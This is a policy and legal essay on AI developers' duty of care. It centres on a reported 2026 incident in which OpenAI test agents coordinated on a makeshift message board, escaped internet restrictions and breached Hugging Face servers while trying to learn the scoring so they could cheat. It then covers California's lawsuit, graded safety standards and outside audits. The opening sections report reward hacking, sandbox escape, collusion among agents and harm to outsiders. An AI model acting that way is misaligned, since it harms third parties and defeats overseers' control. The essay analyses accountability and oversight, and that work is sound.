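The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

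About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, and the rest ran on a research model. OpenAI called the research model "pre-release" in July, according to Axios's *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) described it as a prototype that the company had never intended to release. If a developer's duty begins with release, OpenAI would never have owed one for the model that did most of the damage. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office avoids this result in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* by describing the test as a case in which OpenAI "released" an experimental model. That is far from the word's usual meaning, and a clearer rule would not depend on release at all.

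OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or see its significance |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board and probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
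| 5 July | After an outage, responders found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of a shared internal service | Staff took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the agents' activity, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and made a public statement on 21 July |

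So at least one team knew, more than six weeks before the attack, that agents could get around the limits on internet access. Whether the company knew depends on whether that team's knowledge counts as the company's.

OpenAI also had reason to suspect that the test encouraged cheating. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that about 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. It also found that impossible tasks led agents to search widely for ways to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

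OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with cyberattacks. This made sense for the test, since the filters would have hidden how well a model can hack. That reason does not apply to monitors that read a model's written reasoning and alert staff, because they can do this without interfering with the test. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its large training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they did not run on these evaluations.

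OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The monitors that existed in July may have been less capable than this estimate suggests, because the company has since expanded its system in response to the attack.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. For models in Astra's class, the rule covers every use of tools. It has also moved risky tests into more isolated environments, restricted internet access and clarified who can stop a run or approve its restart. OpenAI is training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

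OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its summary the same day that they "should have". Both statements include the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight", but the summary comes closer to accepting that the company had constructive knowledge.

METR's review does not establish what OpenAI knew. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at the company, focusing mainly on the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. The agreed scope left out the events in May, the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR said it had noted any redaction important to its conclusions.

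### California v. OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He had opened a formal investigation in September, a month after Alabama issued a subpoena. California sued under general law, not under its 2025 agreement with OpenAI over the company's restructuring.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the two claims. The state alleges under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also argues that unsafe testing is a public nuisance because it endangers a considerable number of people and its potential harm outweighs its social value.

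Both claims depend heavily on what OpenAI knew. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the state alleges that the company knowingly tested models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI chose to test the models in a flawed environment although it knew they were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own safety rules by continuing its experiments when its safeguards looked weak, as the technology site iXBT reported in *Калифорния подала в суд на OpenAI из-за атаки ИИ-агентов на Hugging Face* (2026).

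An allegation that staff "ignored" a sign implies actual knowledge of it, while an allegation that they "missed" it implies constructive knowledge at most. The difference could matter to the nuisance claim. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeal court upheld liability against companies that had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing of the hazard. A court might look for similar proof of knowledge against OpenAI, although this case concerns testing rather than marketing.

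Bonta describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. The complaint bases the figure on OpenAI's statement to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, so 80 is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. The state says other episodes involved code databases, information websites and government databases that hold sensitive health information. One alleged episode, in June 2026, involved non-public data from Australian government websites.

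The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the return of money gained unlawfully, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, though misleading statements could add many more violations. The order could affect the company far more than the penalties would.

In reply, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri pointed to the company's technical report, the independent review, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. The state disputes how open the company has been, alleging that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

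OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out resembles the fifth position. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models broke into real systems during testing, so the problem is not unique to OpenAI. But common practice is not a complete defence in negligence, and it does not address the claim that OpenAI misled the public. The safeguards OpenAI added after July also do not show that its earlier ones were adequate.

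As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a ruling or any other further step in the case.

### Which positions cover internal use

Bonta understands the law to mean that people should not "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (quoted in Legal Reader's *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack*). Only two of the five positions already support a duty that broad.

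| Position | Does it cover a model that nobody plans to release? |
|---|---|
| Disclose and keep the plan | Partly. SB 53 requires large developers to plan for risks from internal use and report on them to the state, but it requires a public report only at release |
| Take reasonable care | Yes. The duty protects anyone whom the company's activities foreseeably put at risk. Product liability is less useful, because the company has not supplied a product |
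| Reduce risk as far as practicable | Yes. The duty applies to whoever creates the risk, though the British statute protects only health, safety and welfare |
| Hold until a standard is met | Only if the standard also governs training and testing, as OpenAI's does for models with Critical capability |
| Match competitors | Poorly. A company that cancels a dangerous test does not send customers to a rival's product, so the main argument from marginal risk does not apply |

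To extend the remaining positions, a legislature would have to choose a new starting point for the duty, such as when a system is first able to affect outsiders. But OpenAI believed that its test environment would contain the agents, so under that rule it would have concluded that the duty had not begun.

A better time for the duty to begin is when a model could do serious harm if its containment failed. The developer would then have to check the containment and arrange monitoring before the first risky test. It could not know the model's abilities exactly, but it could estimate them cautiously from earlier models and smaller tests. It also could not use a duty to test as an excuse for running a dangerous model without supervision.

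### Evidence about what was foreseeable

OpenAI could be negligent without having foreseen the attack in detail, because courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, was surprised by the incident and called it "absolutely wild". Her surprise is some evidence that few people would have predicted hundreds of agents working together. It is weaker evidence that few would have predicted the broader danger a court would probably consider, which is that agents might get onto the internet and enter someone else's system.

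Four kinds of evidence would help to settle the question:

- *The dates of the 80 incidents.* If many happened before July and staff knew about them at the time, OpenAI had ample warning. If the company discovered most of them in its later review, they show that the problem was common but not that anyone knew.
- *Messages and decision records from late May to 7 July.* These could show whom the internal team told, why on-call staff let the June run continue, and what the people who approved the restart knew about the agents' behaviour.
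- *The frequency of similar behaviour in training.* METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for this, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's own review found that attempts to probe systems beyond the task became more common during one run that contributed to the research model. It found this only afterwards, so a court would also need to know how easily the company could have checked at the time.
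- *A fair trial of the old monitors.* An independent team could run the monitoring software that existed in June on the agents' records from May and June, without adjusting it to look for what happened later. If it raised clear alerts, OpenAI could have learned of the danger in time with a tool it already had.

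## How a graded standard of effort could be written

A court that decides OpenAI should have foreseen the Hugging Face attack will still have to decide how much effort the company owed. Each of the five positions applies one test to every shortfall. A graded standard would require little effort for a small shortfall and a great deal for a grave one. American air pollution law and industrial safety engineering have both used such standards for decades.

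### Three tiers in the Clean Air Act

The US Clean Air Act has three tiers of pollution control for industrial plants. The Environmental Protection Agency's *RACT/BACT/LAER Clearinghouse (RBLC)*, a public database of permits, explains who must meet each tier.

| Tier | Who must meet it | What it requires | Does cost count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonably available control technology (RACT) | Existing plants in areas with polluted air | The lowest emissions the plant can reach with reasonably available technology | Yes |
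| Best available control technology (BACT) | New or modified major plants in areas with clean air | The greatest reduction that plant can achieve | Yes, but the applicant must justify rejecting a stricter option |
| Lowest achievable emission rate (LAER) | New or modified major plants in areas with polluted air | The strictest limit in any state's plan, or the strictest that a similar plant achieves in practice, whichever is stricter | The definition does not mention it |

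EPA (2024) defines the first tier by technological and economic feasibility. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 7479. Definitions*, a permitting authority sets the second tier case by case and may never allow more pollution than certain other federal standards do. For the third tier, the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* lets a plant's owner avoid another state's limit by proving that it is not achievable, but not a limit that similar plants already meet.

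The law is strictest where the air is already dirty. A new plant in a polluted area must meet the third tier, and its owner must also secure cuts from existing plants nearby to offset the new emissions. The argument from marginal risk implies the opposite, that a developer should have to do less when its rivals are careless.

### How the regulator picks the technology

From 1978, EPA let an applicant for a best available control technology (BACT) permit start with a modest control and explain why each stricter one would be unreasonable. An EPA task force reviewed several years of these permits and found that many applicants had proposed a limit at or near the legal minimum and given stricter options little or no thought. States typically accepted the proposals with little analysis of their own (Calcagni, 1989, *Transmittal of Background Statement on "Top-Down" Best Available Control Technology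 (BACT)*).

In December 1987, EPA reversed the order. EPA (1990) set out the new method in a draft manual:

1. List every available control, including those in use abroad and on similar kinds of plant.
2. Remove any that cannot work on this plant for technical reasons.
3. Rank the rest from most to least effective.
4. Take the most effective control first. The applicant either accepts it or shows that its energy, environmental or economic effects rule it out, and the reasons go on the public record. The next control then gets the same treatment.
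5. Require the most effective control that the applicant has not ruled out.

An applicant that accepts the top option can usually skip the cost analysis of the others, which gives applicants a reason to choose it. An applicant that wants a weaker option cannot merely assert that the top one is "too costly", as Calcagni notes, and must support the claim with objective figures. EPA measures cost in dollars per ton of pollution removed and compares it with what similar plants have paid. The applicant's own ability to afford the control is generally irrelevant. Reviewers can look up earlier permits in the database, which holds up to 72 fields on each.

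The duty does not require applicants to use a control that is still in pilot testing. EPA has also not usually required them to redesign the plant itself, so a company that wants to burn coal does not have to consider a gas turbine. A similar rule for AI would excuse a developer from using an experimental training method. It might also let the developer argue that a less autonomous agent would be a different product.

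### Gaming and disputes

The heavier duties fall on new and modified plants, so owners gain by making a change look small. EPA gives the example of a tyre factory that obtained a permit for new equipment emitting 39 tons of pollution a year, just under the 40-ton threshold for a full review. A few months later, it applied to emit another 12 tons from the same production line. EPA would probably treat the two changes as one project and consider the split an attempt to get around the rules. Routine maintenance is exempt, so owners also have a reason to describe an upgrade as maintenance.

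AI developers would have the same opportunity if a duty applied only to "new" models. OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users as an update to an existing model. A graded standard for AI would have to count related changes together, because otherwise a developer could split a risky release into updates that each look harmless.

Industry and academic critics have both objected to how EPA makes these decisions. In *Options for Addressing EPA's Best Available Control Technology Top-Down Policy*, INGAA, which represents gas pipeline companies, complains that the agency adopted the top-down method internally without inviting public comment. Calcagni defended the policy as a better way to administer an existing duty. In *Risk in Technology-Based Standards*, McCubbin (2005) accused EPA of shielding key parts of its standard-setting from the courts and the public. An AI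 regulator could avoid some of these objections by inviting public comment on its method before applying it and publishing the figures behind each decision.

### Integrity levels in functional safety

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic and software systems that keep machinery safe. It has four Safety Integrity Levels, and engineers assess the risk first to decide which level a system needs.

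Suppose a pressure vessel would burst about once in ten years without protection, and the owner wants no more than one burst in 5,000 years. The protective system must cut the risk by a factor of 500. For systems that act only when something goes wrong, Level 1 means cutting the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, Level 2 by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and so on up to 100,000 at Level 4. The vessel therefore needs a Level 2 system.

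Engineers can use a valve or sensor's record to estimate how often it will fail, but software fails because someone made a mistake in designing it. The standard therefore recommends methods for specifying, designing and testing software, which become more demanding as the level rises. This concentrates effort where people depend most on the system.

The weakness is that a team can follow every recommended method and still write software that fails too often. At the highest level, nobody can check the failure rate by testing. A continuously operating Level 4 system should fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours, and engineers would need about 34,000 years of operation without a dangerous failure to demonstrate that with 95% confidence.

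A company can also lower the required level by claiming that other protections already reduce the risk. If the vessel's owner says that an alarm and an alert operator would prevent nine bursts in ten, the system has to cut the risk only by a factor of 50, and Level 1 is enough. The claim may be true, but the owner saves money by making it.

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads IEC 61508 as advising against AI at Level 2 and above, because AI can make a design harder to understand, predict and test. It reports similar bans at high integrity levels in nuclear plants and aircraft. A developer of general-purpose models therefore could not simply claim one of these levels. It could still reason in the same order, first deciding how much risk must be removed and then how rigorous the work must be.

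### Graded schemes for AI

Most existing schemes for AI grade the model's capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies and found that nine used capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. Under the EU Code of Practice, signatories are to define measurable tiers of systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's SB 53 mentions "multiple-tiered thresholds" but does not require them.

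These schemes give developers little guidance on individual faults. A model below every threshold can still have a serious known shortfall, such as a tendency to encourage self-harm. If a model above a threshold has one grave fault and ten trivial ones, the developer cannot tell from the threshold how much work each deserves.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes tiers of access to AI systems and considers who should assign them. Developers can assign tiers quickly, but without an independent check. Regulators have authority but tend to be slow and to make coarse distinctions. The paper favours independent evaluation bodies, with an international standards body to publish the criteria for each tier and the evidence it requires. The same division of work would suit a standard of effort, since a developer that graded its own faults would have a reason to grade them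 as minor.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that accepted practice for frontier developers already includes keeping comprehensive records of tests and safety measures and having a plan to halt unacceptably risky systems. It relies on a voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and on companies' voluntary commitments. This is weak evidence that the practice is accepted, because NIST lets each organisation apply its framework as it sees fit. The records would still be useful, and a graded standard could require them.

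### A ladder of five steps

The following ladder combines the positions on AI developers' duties with the tiers used for air pollution. No law or published standard contains it. Each step includes the duties of the steps below it.

| Step | What the developer owes | Shortfalls that start here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclose | An honest description of the shortfall | Inconvenience that users can put right |
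| 2. Worth the cost | Every measure that costs less than the harm it prevents | Loss of money, data or property, or injuries that heal |
| 3. Up to a stated multiple | Every measure that costs no more than, say, three times the harm it prevents | Permanent injury or death |
| 4. Best in use anywhere | Protection as good as any developer achieves in practice, whatever the ordinary cost | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage |
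| 5. Hold | No release until the risk is below a limit set in advance | None; shortfalls arrive here from step 4 |

The starting step depends on *severity*, meaning the worst harm the shortfall could credibly cause. A harm is credible if a test, an incident or an expert analysis identifies a specific way it could happen. Without that condition, someone could place every shortfall on the top step by imagining a catastrophe it might cause. The figures for step 4 come from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

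A shortfall moves up one step if any of these is true:

- *Irreversibility.* Nobody could restore what the victims lost, or the developer could not pay for it. Leaked medical records are an example. Permanent injury and death already start a step higher, so irreversibility does not raise them again.
- *Lack of consent.* Most of the expected harm falls on people who never agreed to accept the risk.
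- *Uncertainty.* Credible estimates of the harm differ by a factor of ten or more, or nobody has tested for it.

Two or three of these together still raise the shortfall by only one step, and never beyond step 4. They often overlap, and if each counted separately, almost every fault affecting strangers would lead to a hold.

The top two steps differ in whether an adequate fix is available. If the best protection in use brings the risk below the limit, the developer installs it and releases the system. If it doesn't, the shortfall moves to step 5 and the developer delays the release.

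"Ordinary cost" at step 4 means money, staff, computing and delay. The developer may still reject a measure that creates a comparable danger for someone else. It must match the best developer's performance but may use a different method, because safeguards can be trade secrets. Unlike a factory, which can buy a filter from a supplier, a developer may be unable to obtain a rival's safeguards.

### One step as a rule

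Step 3 could take this form:

*A developer may release a system with a known step 3 shortfall only after it has ranked all available measures from most to least effective and adopted the most effective set it cannot rule out. It may rule out a measure only by showing that the measure costs more than three times the further harm it would prevent. The developer must keep five records and give them to the reviewer before release.*

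The table fills in those records for the invented example, with invented test results.

| Record | What the company enters | When the reviewer should send it back |
|---|---|---|
| The shortfall | The agent exceeded its permissions 10 times in 20,000 test tasks | The company gives a rate but not the number of tasks |
| Options considered | Fixes A, B and C, narrower permissions, and a limited first release | The list omits a measure that a competitor already uses |
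| Costs | $1m, $6m and $40m, with the share due to delay | The company counts postponed sales as lost sales |
| Tests before and after | After Fixes A and B, 5 unauthorised acts in 100,000 tasks | The second test is easier than the first |
| Reasons for stopping | Fix C costs 44 times the further harm it prevents | The company says only that Fix C is too expensive |

The reviewer starts with all three fixes and asks whether Fix C is required. Fix C is far over the limit and Fix B is within it, so the company must implement Fixes A and B. The reviewer never has to ask whether Fix A alone would have been enough, the question a company hoping to spend little would have started with.

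### The invented example on the ladder

This table covers only the agent's frequent small losses. It assumes that a competitor already matches Fix C's performance and that the limit for step 5 is 1 unauthorised act in 50,000 tasks.

| Step | What the company installs | Total cost | Harm to outsiders a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | – | $10m |
| 2 | Fix A | $1m | $4m |
| 3 | Fixes A and B | $7m | $1m |
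| 4 | All three | $47m | $0.1m |
| 5 | All three, or it does not release | $47m | $0.1m |

Each unauthorised act causes a financial loss, so the shortfall starts at step 2. Because the victims are outsiders who never agreed to the risk, it moves to step 3, and the company must install Fixes A and B. If the victims were business customers who had seen the failure rate and accepted it for a lower price, the shortfall would stay at step 2 and Fix A would be enough.

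The possible $20bn disaster is a separate shortfall, and its assessment starts at step 4. Suppose the limit for such disasters is 1 in 5,000 a year, the figure HSE uses for accidents that kill 50 or more people. Credible estimates of the chance run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Fix B halves them, so the most cautious estimate becomes 1 in 2,000, which is still above the limit. If no other developer has better protection, the company must hold the release.

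The company might not have to hold back the whole product. If the agent could credibly cause the disaster only through payment networks, the company could release a version without access to them and keep studying the full version. Grading each shortfall separately makes partial releases like this easier to justify than giving the model a single grade would.

### Measuring effort by input or by result

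A reviewer could measure what a developer puts into safety, such as staff, computing or days of delay, or what changes as a result.

Inputs are easy to count, but grading effort by them rewards waste. A company that spends $7m on Fixes A and B would get the same grade as one that spends $7m on a safety team that changes nothing. A developer whose filter needs 20% more computing would get a higher grade than one whose filter blocks just as many attacks with 2% more. Days of delay are counted from the original launch date, which outsiders often cannot check. Anthropic's critics made that complaint about its postponed training run.

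Results are closer to what matters to victims, but they depend on how the system is tested. OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute reached conflicting findings on GPT-6 Astra. A small test can make a bad system look better than it is, while a developer that tests more thoroughly than its rivals will find more faults and may look worse.

The Clean Air Act combines the two sensibly. A permit normally limits emissions, which is a measure of result. Where nobody can measure the emissions at reasonable cost, the regulator may instead require particular equipment or working practices, and must state as far as possible what reduction they should achieve.

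For AI, the choice could depend on the kind of shortfall. For a measured failure, the rule would set a maximum rate and a minimum number of test tasks. For a weak safeguard, it would set a maximum success rate for attacks by a skilled team with a set amount of time. An untested risk has no result to measure, so the rule would require the developer to run a specified study or restrict access, and to state in advance what size of problem the study could detect.

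### Would the ladder only produce paperwork?

A developer with good lawyers could complete all five records and still release a dangerous model. The early BACT permits suggest this worry is realistic, since applicants treated the required steps as a formality and states approved the results.

Reversing the order of analysis helps because the company has to justify stopping short of the strictest option. A reviewer can also test the claims in the company's records by repeating its trials or comparing its costs with those of other developers. But the method needs a reviewer with the skill and authority to reject the company's justification. If the developer reviews its own file, the method may add little except more documentation.

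Honest records also carry a legal risk, because plaintiffs can use them as evidence of malice, as they did in the Pinto case. A legislature could reduce this risk by providing that a comparison made under the rule is not, by itself, evidence of malice. Companies that hid a shortfall or invented their figures would not get this protection.

### Can one ladder cover different risks?

EPA analyses each pollutant separately, so it can use a common unit, comparing the cost of removing a ton with what other plants paid to remove a ton of the same pollutant. An owner also cannot offset an increase in one pollutant with a cut in another.

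AI shortfalls have no such unit. To apply steps 2 and 3, a reviewer needs a money value for a leaked medical record, a false accusation or a suicide, and a different value could change the verdict. Ziosi and colleagues found no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI risks, so estimates of how often these harms will occur may be no more certain than these money values.

The ladder avoids part of the difficulty by sorting shortfalls into broad classes of harm and judging each one separately, so a reviewer does not have to decide how many leaked records are as bad as one death. But this makes the standard somewhat arbitrary at the boundaries, where $1.1bn of expected damage brings a much heavier duty than $900m.

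Judging each shortfall separately does not work when fixing one makes another worse. OpenAI's limits on Astra's cyber abilities hinder criminals, but they also slow people trying to repair security flaws. The reviewer would have to weigh one danger against the other, and the ladder has no formula for doing so. A public database of past decisions could at least make those judgements more consistent, provided developers first agree on what counts as one unauthorised act or one successful attack.

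## How outsiders could verify the effort

A graded standard of effort relies on the developer's own records of its shortfalls, fixes and reasons for stopping. A developer can fill in those records carelessly or dishonestly, so an outsider has to compare them with what the developer did.

### Four things to check

An outsider may want to know four things, and evidence about one of them seldom settles another.

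| Check | Question | Access an outsider needs | What public documents can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Did the developer follow the steps it promised? | Decision records, release checklists and interviews with staff | Whether a promised document appeared, and when |
| Existence | Is the mitigation switched on everywhere it should be? | Settings and logs for every route by which people use the model | That the developer says it is |
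| Effectiveness | Does it reduce the harm as much as the developer claims? | Time to attack the system, with safeguards on and off | Test results that the developer or an evaluator has published |
| Reasons | Did the developer have a good reason to do no more? | Cost estimates, rejected options and the people who decided | The reasons the developer chose to give |

A lapse at Anthropic shows why outsiders need to check separately that a safeguard is in place. In May 2025 the company launched Claude Opus 4 with filters to block help with biological weapons. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the filters were off for 11 months on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. A setting meant for internal use had disabled the blocking and the logging of alerts. The gap covered about 50,000 contractors and nearly 133 million exchanges.

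Anthropic discovered the problem itself and disclosed it in its August 2026 Risk Report. It had another model search the old exchanges, and staff who read the suspicious ones found no clearly malicious use. It still raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from very low to low but not negligible. An outsider could have learned from Anthropic's documents that the filters existed and found them working in the public product, but only someone with access to the contractors' platforms could have found the gap.

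### Grading the published plans

The easiest way to scrutinise developers is to read what they have promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the plans of 12 companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A plan scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and up to 100% for exemplary detail, and phrases like "may consider" earned less than firm commitments. One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

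Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most of the 12 companies could triple their scores, to 54%, by copying the best provision that any of them had published on each criterion.

One criterion asked whether the company had a clear policy to put development on hold if it could not achieve the safeguards it needed. Nobody scored above 50%, and eight companies scored 25% or less. The four best plans all had gaps:

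- OpenAI promised to halt development at its Critical threshold but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use.
- Anthropic promised to pause training and mentioned withdrawal as a last resort, but its wording about released models was weaker.
- Meta promised to stop only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, which excludes dangers that other systems already pose.
- xAI said only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

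Anthropic's mark is out of date because it applies to version 2.2 of the company's policy, and version 3 dropped the general promise to pause.

The study also found that no plan set a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attacks. Without a target, an outsider can measure how often attacks succeed but can't tell whether the developer kept its commitment.

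The grades depend heavily on the graders' choices. SaferAI's founder helped write the proposal that the criteria come from, and SaferAI contributed to the plan of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this study, but another assessor, AI Lab Watch, looked at a wider range of evidence and gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%.

A larger limitation is that Stelling and colleagues graded companies' promises, not their conduct. A company with good but undocumented practices scores badly, while one that breaks its promises can still score well. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its plan promised to share test results. Outsiders could catch that failure because model cards are public documents, but they could not have caught a skipped internal review in the same way.

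### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every audit state how much confidence it can support, and defines four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
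| 2: moderate | Months | Samples of test logs, decision records, past incidents, full safety cases and staff from several teams | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1m or more |
| 3: high | Years | All models, training data and internal messages about safety | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

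Level 1 auditors mostly take the company's word for how it works. They can report, for instance, that in three weeks they found no sign that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Level 2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests, which can expose a company that reported only its best results. They also check that the model they examined is the one customers use.

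At Level 3, auditors can examine anything and should catch most concealment. Level 4 assumes that a well-funded company is actively trying to cheat. It is modeled on how arms control treaties are verified, and Brundage and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China might need it.

They recommend Level 1 for all frontier developers and Level 2 soon for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought Level 1 was already achievable and expected Level 2 to be ready by mid-year. Level 3 might follow in early 2027 and Level 4 late that year, if companies and governments invested heavily. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from a rule requiring audits, but they are open about what each level would miss.

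### Anthropic's outside reviews

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for two kinds of outside review. The first, external review, examines a Risk Report. Anthropic must arrange one in either of two situations:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model, and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot meaningfully judge its conclusions.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

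Anthropic selects the reviewer after consulting its board, and the trust must approve the choice. The reviewer cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on AI companies for its income. It receives a copy with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic asks it to comment publicly within 30 days on the reasoning, the points where it disagrees and the redactions in the public version.

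This review can come too late to affect a release. Risk Reports do not accompany each new model, and the reviewer may receive the report up to a week after the board does. An outsider may therefore not see Anthropic's reasons until customers are already using the model.

The second kind is a procedural review. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to assess whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review does not cover whether the results were safe. The policy gives the trust no role in choosing this reviewer and does not require Anthropic to publish the findings.

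External review has a longer public record. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, the first of which appeared about four months before the policy required any. For the first review, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report, a critique by Anthropic staff, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. The evidence for a later review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, included five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

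According to Mowshowitz's summary of one finding, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. A simple pass or fail would not show that a reviewer accepted a developer's conclusion but doubted the argument for it.

METR has also tested whether safeguards work. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and in October 2026 METR published a similar three-week test at OpenAI, with Redwood Research. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a wider assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which METR had more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations.

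### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions.

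This is a change from when Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 plans and found that none promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, though a source said Anthropic had since become more open.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier and is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic itself thinks an evaluator of frontier models needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. An evaluator that needs permission to publish does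 not meet the last condition.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens the company's case. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argues that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that the METR staff will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He still prefers the arrangement to having none. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish what it finds.

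### What a safety case can prove

The developer's reasons depend more on judgement than the other three things to check, and a safety case is the fullest way to set them out. The developer starts with a claim, such as "this agent is safe enough for office work", divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A reviewer can test whether the smaller claims support the main one and whether the evidence is sound. If so, the case shows that the developer's conclusion follows from what it knew, but not that it looked for every danger or that its assumptions will still hold after release.

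In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) identify another limit, which is that a good safety case is no longer enough to show that its writers understood the system. Companies now decide under time pressure, and staff can use AI to write a case that reads well although nobody understands it. An executive could approve a release based on such a document and be unable to explain why the system is safe.

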